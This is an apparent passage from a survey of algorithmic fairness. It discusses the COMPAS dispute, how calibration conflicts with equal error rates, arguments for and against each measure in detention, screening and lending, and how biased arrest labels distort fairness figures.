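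Their neatest result is a formula for the share of combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates that are compatible with a given tolerance. With base rates of 30 and 50 percent and a tolerance of five points on each measure, the share is 75 percent. However, the third measure in the formula is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Accuracy conflicts with error-rate balance much less than positive predictive value does. For example, the tool in the previous section, with error rates of 20 percent in both groups, is 80 percent accurate in both, even though its positive predictive values differ by 17 points. The 75 percent figure therefore has little bearing on the COMPAS dispute.

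Bell and colleagues found no such formula for positive predictive value, so they counted possible combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. More combinations were possible when the base rates were close together, when both were near 50 percent, and when the positive predictive value was high.

A tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative gap. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50 percent, a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 30 percent, while a second group has rates of 30, 5 and 25 percent. The positive predictive values are then 87.5 and 86.5 percent, so the groups differ by at most five points on both error rates and on predictive value. But people without the outcome are twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

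For this reason, Bell and colleagues switched to ratios for real data, and required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference group's. They used five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh, and American census data covering topics such as income and employment. They combined the outcomes with attributes such as sex, race and education to get 32 cases. In each case they looked for a set of people to flag that kept all three ratios within this range without lowering the overall positive predictive value, which they capped at 70 percent.

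Such a set existed in 29 of the 32 cases for at least some number of people flagged, and in 15 of those cases it existed for any number. The three exceptions were the Ukrainian language exam by sex, the German exam by urban or rural home, and loan defaults by education. Dividing people more finely did not consistently make the problem harder. For five census outcomes, Bell and colleagues compared groups defined by race with groups defined by race and sex combined. The finer division widened the largest difference in base rates every time, but it narrowed the workable range only for income, where the upper limit fell from 50 to 35 percent of people flagged. The range stayed the same for employment and mobility and widened for medical coverage and travel time.

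The 29 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, for three reasons:

- In 24 of the 32 cases the base rates differed by less than ten points. The difference in the Broward data is 12 points.
- A ratio of 0.8 is generous for positive predictive value. If flags are right 70 percent of the time in the reference group, they need to be right only 56 percent of the time in another group.
- The search chose whom to flag by looking at the true outcomes. It could therefore place the errors wherever they balanced the rates, which no real model can do. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes those choices from the features alone.

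The research shows that base rates often allow smaller gaps between groups than the theorems suggest. In Broward County, for example, a tool could have had false-positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 32 percent for white defendants, with false-negative rates of 37 and 32 percent and positive predictive values of 64 and 58 percent. Every gap would have been six points or less, and the error rates for both groups combined would have been about the same as those of COMPAS. The base rates alone therefore did not force error-rate gaps of 20 points. These figures do not establish that anyone could have built such a tool from the information COMPAS collects.

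### Equal error rates at one cutoff

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require that the score be calibrated but that error rates be equal only for the decisions people make with it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows when this is possible, assuming that a decision-maker, such as a lender or a court, applies the same fixed cutoff to everyone.

If a score is calibrated, then in each group, the share of flagged people who have the outcome equals their average score, which is at or above the cutoff. Similarly, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome is below the cutoff. Any set of flags that meets both conditions in every group can come from a calibrated score. One such score assigns each flagged person the outcome rate among flagged people in their group, and each unflagged person the rate among unflagged people in their group.

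In the error-balanced version of the two-group example, a score can be calibrated and still give equal error rates. Among flagged people, 70 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B have the outcome. Among unflagged people, the figures are 37 and 20 percent. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the score is calibrated within both groups. A cutoff of 0.45 produces the same flags as before, so the error rates stay equal.

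The example also shows what this costs:

- **Accuracy.** The mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.207. About 200 people in group A lose their high scores at random, and about 130 low scorers in group B rise above the cutoff, also at random.
- **Predictive parity.** Flags are still right much more often in group A than in group B.
- **Dependence on the cutoff.** If the decision-maker uses a cutoff of 0.6, no calibrated score based on the same information can equalise the error rates, except one that flags nobody.
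- **Average scores.** People without the outcome now average 0.45 in group A and 0.27 in group B, a wider gap than the original 0.38 and 0.24. A judge who looks at the scores themselves would see a larger disparity than before.

Reich and Vijaykumar reduce the loss of accuracy with a method that searches for the most accurate score meeting both conditions. It still has to randomise some scores, and it treats each group separately. When they applied it to the Broward COMPAS scores with a cutoff of 0.54, it eliminated the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. They can also design a score for a range of cutoffs, but this makes a solution harder to find and reduces accuracy further.

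One simulation used data from an American household survey to model a lender. The aim was to give creditworthy people the same chance of a loan whether or not they had studied beyond secondary school. With the most accurate model, the lender approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants in the more educated group and 66.1 percent in the less educated group. With the adjusted score, it approved 72.7 percent of both, and its loss rose by only about 3 percent. In this simulation, withholding sensitive features from the model was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups. The lender approved 60.3 percent of those in the more educated group and 51.8 percent in the less educated group, and its loss was 14 percent higher than with the most accurate model.

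### Outcomes that vary by degree

The theorems assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which an imperfect score for a continuous outcome is both calibrated and balanced, despite a large difference between the groups. Suppose the outcome is the cost of a patient's care, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's inputs show only whether the cost will be above 0.5, so it predicts 0.75 for the expensive half of patients and 0.25 for the cheap half. Group A makes up 90 percent of the expensive half and 10 percent of the cheap half, but within each half, cost does not depend on group.

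The average cost is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Patients with the same prediction have the same average cost in both groups, and patients with the same cost always get the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold exactly, although the model gives the same prediction for a cost of 0.55 as for one of 0.95.

This depends on the model's one input explaining the entire difference between the groups. The conflict also returns if a hospital turns the cost into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether it exceeds 0.8. The calibrated probabilities are then 0.4 for the expensive half and 0 for the cheap half. Patients whose cost stays below 0.8 have an average score of 0.34 in group A and 0.025 in group B. A developer who predicts amounts may therefore avoid the conflict, but a hospital can reintroduce it by setting a threshold for the outcome.

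The link between accuracy and fairness is also weaker when the outcome is continuous. A more accurate score always has a smaller budget when the outcome is yes-or-no, but a gain in accuracy can make the budget larger when the outcome is continuous, because the budget then depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated at the outcome levels where one group is more common.

### Behaviour that responds to the rule

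The theorems also take the base rates as given, but a tax audit or a benefit rule can change how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) uses this effect to make the base rates equal. In its model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule. Compliance has a private cost, which may be higher on average in one group. An algorithm receives a noisy signal of what the person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. People comply if the cost is no more than the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much compliance raises the probability of getting one.

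The institution can first randomise some decisions so that the error rates are the same in both groups. It can then adjust the value of a favourable decision for each group until both comply at the same rate. When the base rates and error rates are equal, the positive predictive values are equal too. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model. They stress that the result does not contradict the earlier theorems, which allow all the criteria to hold when base rates are equal.

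The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. In one of the paper's examples, without any incentive, 50 percent of group X would comply but only 16 percent of group Y, whose costs are higher throughout. Rewarding members of group Y for a favourable decision, while giving members of group X nothing for the same decision, raises group Y's compliance to 50 percent. If one group's costs are higher throughout, some unequal treatment of this kind is unavoidable.

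Equal rewards can work when the groups' costs overlap in a different way. In a second example, the same reward raises compliance from 50 and 16 percent to 84 percent in both groups. In a third, equal consequences equalise compliance only if they penalise it. Compliance then falls from 50 and 84 percent to 16 percent in both groups, so the rule satisfies the fairness criteria but reduces the compliance it was meant to increase.

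The approach suits settings such as tax compliance, where people can respond to the rule in advance. Penn and Patty say it does not fit behaviour that is fixed or in the past, such as criminal history and medical diagnoses. The institution must also know how costly compliance is in each group and have the authority to set different penalties or rewards. A developer who supplies a model to someone else would rarely have that knowledge or authority.

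### Weaker forms of calibration

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that relaxing calibration to a weaker condition, base rate tracking, does not avoid the conflict with equal error rates. Base rate tracking requires only that the average score minus the base rate be the same in every group. Suppose two-thirds of one group and one-third of another have the outcome. A model that gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2 satisfies base rate tracking. It is miscalibrated because it overstates risk, but it does so by the same amount, 1/6, in both groups.

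The proof uses the generalised error rates from Pleiss and colleagues. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and let v be 1 minus the average score of people with it. For a group with base rate p,

average score − base rate = x − p(x + v).

Equal error rates make x and v the same in both groups, and base rate tracking makes the left-hand side the same, so p(x + v) must be the same too. That is possible only if the base rates are equal or x + v is zero, which means the score is perfect. Stewart and colleagues also show that comparing the ratio of average score to base rate, instead of the difference, gives the same result. A developer therefore cannot avoid the conflict by shifting or rescaling every score in the same way.

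COMPAS does not satisfy base rate tracking either. *Reevaluating COMPAS* used four measures of how far ethnic groups' average scores depart from their reoffending rates, and found significant deviations on all four. This complicates the usual summary of the dispute, which is that COMPAS passes the tests that start from the prediction and fails only those that start from the outcome.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a still weaker condition, "spanning", that is compatible with equal error rates. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group, which rules out a model that gives everyone in a group a score above the group's base rate. Spanning is easy to satisfy. If scores can only be 0 or 1, any tool that flags at least one person in each group and leaves at least one unflagged satisfies it,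 however often the tool is wrong. Nielsen and Stewart present spanning as one necessary condition among others and do not claim that it is enough for fairness.

Some gaps have nothing to do with a conflict between measures. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that equalising performance on even a single measure can reduce accuracy when one group is harder to predict. If the best possible model makes errors for 5 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, equalising the rates requires raising group A's error rate to at least 20 percent. A model too simple to capture the patterns in one group can also produce a gap that more data will not close. In that case a more flexible model might help both groups, so a developer who finds a large gap has reason to check the model before attributing the gap to base rates.

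## Whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates

If either calibration or error rates had no moral weight, a developer could ignore that measure and the conflict between them would disappear. Some philosophers and computer scientists say this about error rates, and one prominent legal scholar says something close to it about calibration. Wrong predictions do different harm in different settings, so it helps to test the arguments on three: a court deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, a clinic screening patients for a disease, and a bank deciding on a loan.

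### The argument for calibration

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, defends calibration with an argument about thresholds. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People who use a risk score treat it as evidence of how likely the outcome is.
2. A risk threshold reflects how the decision-maker weighs false positives against false negatives.
3. If the same score goes with different outcome rates in two groups, one cutoff on the score amounts to two different thresholds of risk.
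4. It is unfair to hold two groups to different thresholds of risk unless errors cost one group more than the other.

A detention threshold depends on how much weight a court gives to each kind of error. Suppose that detaining someone does 1 unit of harm and preventing a violent crime does 2 units of good. Detaining a person with risk r then has an expected net benefit of 2r − 1, which is positive only when r is above 0.5. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the general rule that the threshold should equal the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. A court that detains Black defendants at a risk of 40 percent and white defendants at 50 percent is therefore treating detention as less harmful, or the crime as more harmful, when the defendant is Black.

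A miscalibrated score has the same effect even if nobody intends it. In Long's example, among defendants with a score of 8, 80 percent of white defendants are rearrested but only 60 percent of Black defendants. If a judge detains everyone with that score, 20 percent of these white defendants and 40 percent of these Black defendants are detained needlessly.

COMPAS is miscalibrated by sex, though not by race. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward data and found that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who uses one cutoff for everyone will detain some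 women who pose less risk than men the judge releases.

The obvious way to fix miscalibration between men and women is to let the tool take sex into account, as Wisconsin does. Calibration can therefore conflict with the idea that a fair model ignores group membership. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) says he would rather give up that idea than calibration.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) objects that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, while fairness mostly concerns what to do. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The right action differs even though the belief is the same, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than wrongly holding someone liable for damages.

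Hellman's examples show that an accurate probability does not settle what to do, but an inaccurate one can still cause harm. Once a court has fixed its threshold, a score that overstates one group's risk leads to more detention for that group. Hellman partly allows for this when she says that what matters is how a test is inaccurate, since marking a group too generously may be less troubling than marking it too harshly. The argument for calibration still holds despite her objection, but it depends on users reading the scale the same way for everyone. A judge who knows that a woman's 7 is equivalent to a man's 5 can correct for the difference, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges do.

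### How a calibrated score can still discriminate

None of these authors thinks calibration is enough. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. He announces that he will detain anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. In both groups, 20 percent of defendants would reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20 percent. Every score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet he detains only Black defendants.

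The trick is visible in the error rates. If half of the Black defendants are in the lowest category and a quarter are in each of the other two, he detains 250 of every 1,000 of them, including 150 who would not have reoffended. His false-positive rate is 19 percent for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. The two groups reoffend at the same rate, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap.

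Hedden's example of people, coins and rooms shows that an error gap between groups does not prove discrimination, even when the groups have equal base rates.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden takes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better from the information available, and the predictor does not use room membership.

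In the table, a flag is a prediction of heads, and the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
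| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. He argues that a perfectly fair predictor cannot violate a necessary condition of fairness, so the other ten are not necessary conditions. Predictive parity is one of the ten, so the example counts against Northpointe's test as well as ProPublica's.

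Hedden argues that the coin predictions would involve no unfairness between the rooms even if payoffs were attached to them. This answers the objection that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair because nothing depends on it. He also replaces the coins with real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and assigns the people to rooms at random. Their histories may include plenty of injustice, but a calibrated model's predictions are still not unfair to them on account of their room.

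A more serious objection, which Hedden himself grants, is that race and sex are not like rooms. Unlike a person's room, race has been a basis of oppression and affects the features a model uses. Human behaviour is not a matter of chance in the way a coin toss is, and real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms do. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (summarised in Hertweck 2023), argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, as its subtitle states.

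This reply limits the scope of Hedden's conclusion without refuting it. A single counterexample can show that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every conceivable case, but not that they are unnecessary when courts make predictions about groups with a history of unequal treatment.

The example also supports calibration less than it may seem to, because the predictor uses the true chances as its scores and so would be calibrated whatever the coins' biases. Hedden says that the example contains no positive argument for calibration. He separately argues, in brief, that if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, relying on it seems to treat people differently because of their group. This argument is close to Long's and has the same strengths and limits.

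The coin predictor and the dishonest official both have calibrated scores, equal base rates and unequal error rates. But the official discarded information about white defendants, while the coin labels contain everything anyone could know. A confusion matrix can't show this difference, so an auditor has to examine what available information the developer left out and why.

### Error rates and people far from the threshold

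The predictor makes fewer mistakes in room A because most of the coins there are far from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. If a decision-maker holds two groups to different standards, the difference affects people near the threshold. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Two groups held to the same standard can therefore have different error rates just because risk is distributed differently within each group.

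Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this criticism to every measure computed from a confusion matrix, including positive predictive value. They argue that developers should produce the most accurate risk estimates possible and that decision-makers should apply the same threshold to everyone. Such estimates are usually calibrated, but they regard calibration as incidental to what makes the approach fair. In their view, the impossibility theorems mainly show conflicts between flawed criteria.

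Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured what would be lost in Broward County by departing from a single threshold. They trained a new model on 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. They then compared rules that would each detain 30 percent of defendants.

The single-threshold rule that prevents the most violent crime detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32 and 14 percent, respectively. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule with equal false-positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group, which in this case was higher for Black defendants. Under that rule, 14 percent of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and violent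 crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7 percent. Requiring equal detention rates instead raised these figures to 17 and 9 percent.

Equalizing false-positive rates would mean detaining about 4 of every 100 defendants who would otherwise be released, and releasing another 4, with higher risks, who would otherwise be detained. Both changes harm identifiable kinds of people, and anyone who demands equal false-positive rates has to accept those harms or offset them in some other way. But the harms do not settle what is fair, because a society can decide that a fairer distribution of wrongful detention is worth some loss of safety. The estimates also depend on violent arrests being an accurate record of violent crime, and the case for a single threshold rests on the assumption that detention harms everyone equally.

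### Whether anyone can complain about a higher false-positive rate

Long goes further and argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His example is a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so 80 percent of her Bs are deserved in both sections. But the false-positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that got a B, is 10 percent in section 1 and 40 percent in section 2.

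Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a student in section 1. Long answers with what he calls the no-preference argument:

1. A higher false-positive rate in Filbert's section gives him no reason to wish he had been in the other one.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that the difference is procedurally unfair.
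3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. Long supports this claim by noting that a B is equally reliable in both sections, so a student with a B faces a 20 percent chance of a mistake in either. But the example's numbers imply that an A is more reliable in section 1, where 18 of the 20 As are deserved, than in section 2, where only 6 of the 10 are. The grades have predictive parity for Bs but are not calibrated overall.

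The example leaves open why good papers fare so much worse in section 2. The teacher may read every paper in the same way, and the good papers in section 2 may happen to be less clearly good. Filbert's paper would then have received a B in either section, and Long would be right that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. Or she may read papers from section 2 more suspiciously. The counts could be exactly the same, but Filbert would then have an excellent reason to prefer section 1. Long's claim depends on the teacher applying one standard to the same evidence, and neither the false-positive rate nor the reliability of a B can establish that she does.

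Long's second argument imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have the higher base rate, so equalising the false-positive rates would mean raising their threshold and paying fewer of them. Some white defendants would then receive the money while equally risky Black defendants did not. The example shows that fairness does not always require equal false-positive rates. However, someone who thinks equal rates matter only when being flagged is a burden can accept this and still require them for detention.

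Long also explains why equal error rates appeal to people. If a court knew which defendants would not reoffend and still had to detain some of them, it should choose by a lottery that gives each of them the same chance, whatever their race. The lottery would have equal false-positive rates across races. A real court does not know who these defendants are, so it can only act on each defendant's risk.

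### The argument from who bears the cost

The lottery suggests an argument for equal error rates. A defendant who would not have reoffended, and whom a judge detains because of a flag, loses his liberty for the sake of other people's safety. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. When a public policy places such a heavy burden on people who have done nothing to warrant it, and does so more often in one group, the state owes them a justification. Unequal base rates help explain the gap, but it is less clear that they justify it to these people, who did not reoffend and so did not raise the base rate.

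Under the infra-marginality argument, a court might justify unequal error rates by saying that it used one standard and the best evidence it had. This justification holds only if the evidence was sound and the standard properly accounted for the harm. The argument from burdens therefore still shows that unequal error rates need a justification, though not that the rates must be equal.

Hellman develops a version of this view, arguing that the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate should be the same for each group. She starts from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A society that applied this maxim to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would be discriminating. The COMPAS ratios, 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, look like evidence of this kind of discrimination.

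Hellman then accepts the infra-marginality argument and concedes that this appearance is misleading. The maxim concerns people with the same amount of evidence against them, but the error rates cover everyone. If one group contains more people with strong evidence against them, its ratio will differ even when the standard is the same.

Hellman still holds that unequal error ratios are a reason for suspicion. They give a developer reason to check more carefully whether the records are biased, and to ask whether the model adds to an earlier injustice, which she calls compounding injustice. Suppose that people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that uses this fact may predict accurately, but it also keeps people in prison longer because they were abused.

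Hedden's conclusion is compatible with this weaker claim, since he allows that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group has. The ratio can also hide differences between groups. If a tool has error rates of 10 and 20 percent for one group and 20 and 40 percent for another, the ratio is the same for both, although the second group's rates are twice as high. The two rates are therefore more useful than the ratio alone for finding signs of unfairness.

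### Whether calibration is always required

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which for their purposes mostly means making members of a social group worse off than others.

In the first example, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts whether they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping a film is worth 0. If someone will like a film with probability p, the expected value of watching it is 2p − 1, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. The service's scores are calibrated for women but not for men. When Bob follows the same rule as Ann, he therefore watches some films he should have skipped and skips some he should have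 watched. If this happens to men generally, the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women receive the same number of wrong recommendations, but the films wrongly recommended to men have a 10 percent chance of pleasing them, while those wrongly recommended to women have a 40 percent chance. Each wrong recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

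The other example is a judge deciding on parole. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge starts with a calibrated score and applies different thresholds to men and women so that the error rates are equal. The resulting labels "high risk" and "low risk" mean different things for men and women. But men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to stay in prison, so neither group is worse off, and Loi and Heitz conclude that there is no discrimination.

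Two features of the parole case weaken it as an argument against calibration. First, the underlying score is still calibrated, and only the labels are not. Second, Long already accepts separate thresholds when errors are worse for one group, so he disagrees with Loi and Heitz mainly about what justifies separate thresholds. A developer could satisfy both sides by supplying a calibrated score and leaving the thresholds to the court.

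The conclusion also depends on which people are included when averaging the harm. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent in each. The judge wrongly imprisons 100 people in the first group and 140 in the second. The average harm is equal among people who would not reoffend, but across all defendants it is 40 percent higher in the second group. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote that averaging over all defendants would require a different rule, which still need not be calibrated. The choice between these averages is a moral judgement and cannot be derived from a formula.

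In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives another reason to doubt that fairness always requires calibration. He argues that when hiring is done without algorithms, people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to make the process unfairly biased.

### Changing what follows from a flag

All of these arguments start from a fixed set of possible decisions. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma comes from looking only at the moment of decision, and proposes moving from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. If a court can only detain or release people, every way of distributing its errors will wrong someone. The court or the legislature could also ask why the groups' risks differ and whether detention is the right response to risk.

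Mayson (2019) makes a proposal of this kind for criminal justice in *Bias In, Bias Out*, arguing that officials should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever they can. Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion by comparing a risk tool to a congestion charge. If the charge burdens poor drivers most, a government can keep it and cut their income tax, which may work better than building exemptions into the charge.

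If a COMPAS flag led to help with housing or drug treatment, the error rates would stay the same, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary offer of help. The false-negative rate would be more worrying, because white reoffenders would miss out on help more often than Black reoffenders. The same results would then seem to disadvantage white defendants rather than Black defendants.

Developers can rarely make such changes themselves. Hedden points out that a company selling a tool to police departments can advise them on its use but may have no power to require them to follow that advice, and that a local agency cannot rewrite national policy. Green's argument is therefore mostly addressed to governments and organisations that use a model, but it also gives developers a reason to state which use they assumed when calculating the fairness figures.

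### Detention, screening and lending

The argument about burdens is strongest for **detention**, because a flag hurts the defendant and mostly benefits others. Calibration still matters, since a judge reading the scores needs a 7 to mean the same for everyone. The case for a single threshold depends on detention being equally harmful to everyone, and its defenders do not insist that it is. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that detaining Black defendants might do more harm to society, and Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that it is worse for them and their communities. If the harm were 20 percent greater, the threshold in the earlier calculation would rise from 50 to 60 percent for Black defendants. That would lower their false-positive rate, but only by as much as the extra harm warrants, which may not be enough to make the rates equal.

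Long also accepts that each wrongful detention may do more damage in a community that already has many. A court would then need to know the false-positive rate to set its threshold properly, even if it did not want to equalise that rate across groups.

**Screening** usually serves the person who takes the test, which changes the argument. Hellman gives invented results for 100 people in each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

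| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, sick | 60 | 16 |
| Positive test, healthy | 20 | 5 |
| Negative test, sick | 6 | 22 |
| Negative test, healthy | 14 | 57 |
| Chance of being sick after a positive test | 75% | 76% |
| Chance of being sick after a negative test | 30% | 28% |
| False-positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False-negative rate | 9% | 58% |

The test is almost perfectly calibrated between the groups, and Green and Blue patients learn about as much as each other from the result. But it misses more than half of the sick Blues. Nobody in the debate has a good reason to match the false-negative rates by making the test worse for Greens, since that would leave 38 sick Greens undiagnosed instead of 6 without helping any Blues.

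A better response is to look at the patients who test negative. In both groups, nearly 30 percent of them are sick. Hellman describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The chance of infection was tiny, but untreated rabies is fatal. By the same reasoning, if this disease is dangerous and treatment is safe, the clinic should treat everyone, and the gap disappears. If the treatment is risky major surgery, the clinic may be right to operate only after a positive test, and the missed Blues need a more accurate test. The clinic can spot the problem from the false-negative rates, but choosing a remedy depends on the patients' actual risks, and the clinic needs calibration to know those.

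Lending shows most clearly why calibration is not enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the dishonest scoring methods they describe to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 15 percent. In one neighbourhood, the credit records of 600 applicants imply a risk of 5 percent, and those of another 400 imply 42.5 percent. If the bank scores them by neighbourhood alone, all 1,000 get a score of 20 percent. The score is calibrated, but the bank turns away the 600 applicants whose risk is only 5 percent. The false-positive rate of 100 percent should prompt people to ask what information the bank ignored.

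Lending to riskier applicants from one group to equalise the error rates would not necessarily help that group, because borrowers who default pay fees and damage their credit. But a single threshold is not neutral either, because the bank sets it to serve its own interests. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's interests, so that "bias" means a departure from maximum profit. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that the most profitable threshold may not be best for society, and that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

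Across the three cases, the literature does not favor one family of measures for every use. Calibration is the more plausible requirement when people such as judges, patients or film viewers read a score as a probability and act on it. Fairness does not always require equal error rates, as the coin and cash-payment examples show, but unequal rates need an explanation because they show who bears the mistakes and can reveal discrimination that calibration misses. The case for predictive parity is the weakest because it fails in the coin example, is as vulnerable to infra-marginality as the error rates are, and leaves out everyone who was not flagged. A developer who published only one family of figures could not justify omitting the other by saying it has no bearing on fairness.

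## How outcome labels, thresholds and small groups change the figures

A developer can publish both error rates and calibration figures and still mislead readers. Before computing either, someone has to decide what to record as the outcome, where to set the threshold, whose records to test on and how to sort people into groups. Each decision can change the figures substantially.

### Rearrest and reoffending

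A label is the recorded outcome that a developer uses to train or test a model. ProPublica's label was a new arrest, but a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and the figures become misleading if they catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. The police arrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 50 percent in group B, so the recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent. A model that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.3 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 is calibrated for rearrest. But the average risk of reoffending is 0.4 in both groups, so the scores differ only because the police arrest a larger share of reoffenders in group A.

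Arrests measure offending less accurately for some crimes than for others. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite limited evidence that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offenses more than twice as often.

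Chouldechova warned in 2017 that findings about fairness might mislead for this reason. The later paper calculates how many "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being caught, it would take to overturn a finding. For simplicity, it assumes that the police caught every Black reoffender and missed some white ones. Twenty hidden recidivists among the white defendants in Broward County, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make COMPAS fail a standard test of calibration. This is a worst case, but arrest data alone cannot rule it out.

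The table shows how the gaps in error rates would change if the two groups really reoffended equally often. For that to be true in ProPublica's data, 296 white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested. The table adds them to the published counts under two assumptions about how often COMPAS flagged them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White, if flagged as often as known reoffenders | White, if flagged as often as people with no new arrest |
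|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 16.3% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 54.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 77.3% | 67.2% |

Under both assumptions, one of the error gaps grows and the other stays the same. COMPAS also does worse on Northpointe's measure, because its flags are now wrong more often for Black defendants. No other way of distributing the 296 people would close either error gap. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that error rates could not be equal at this threshold.

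A biased label can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. If 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending.

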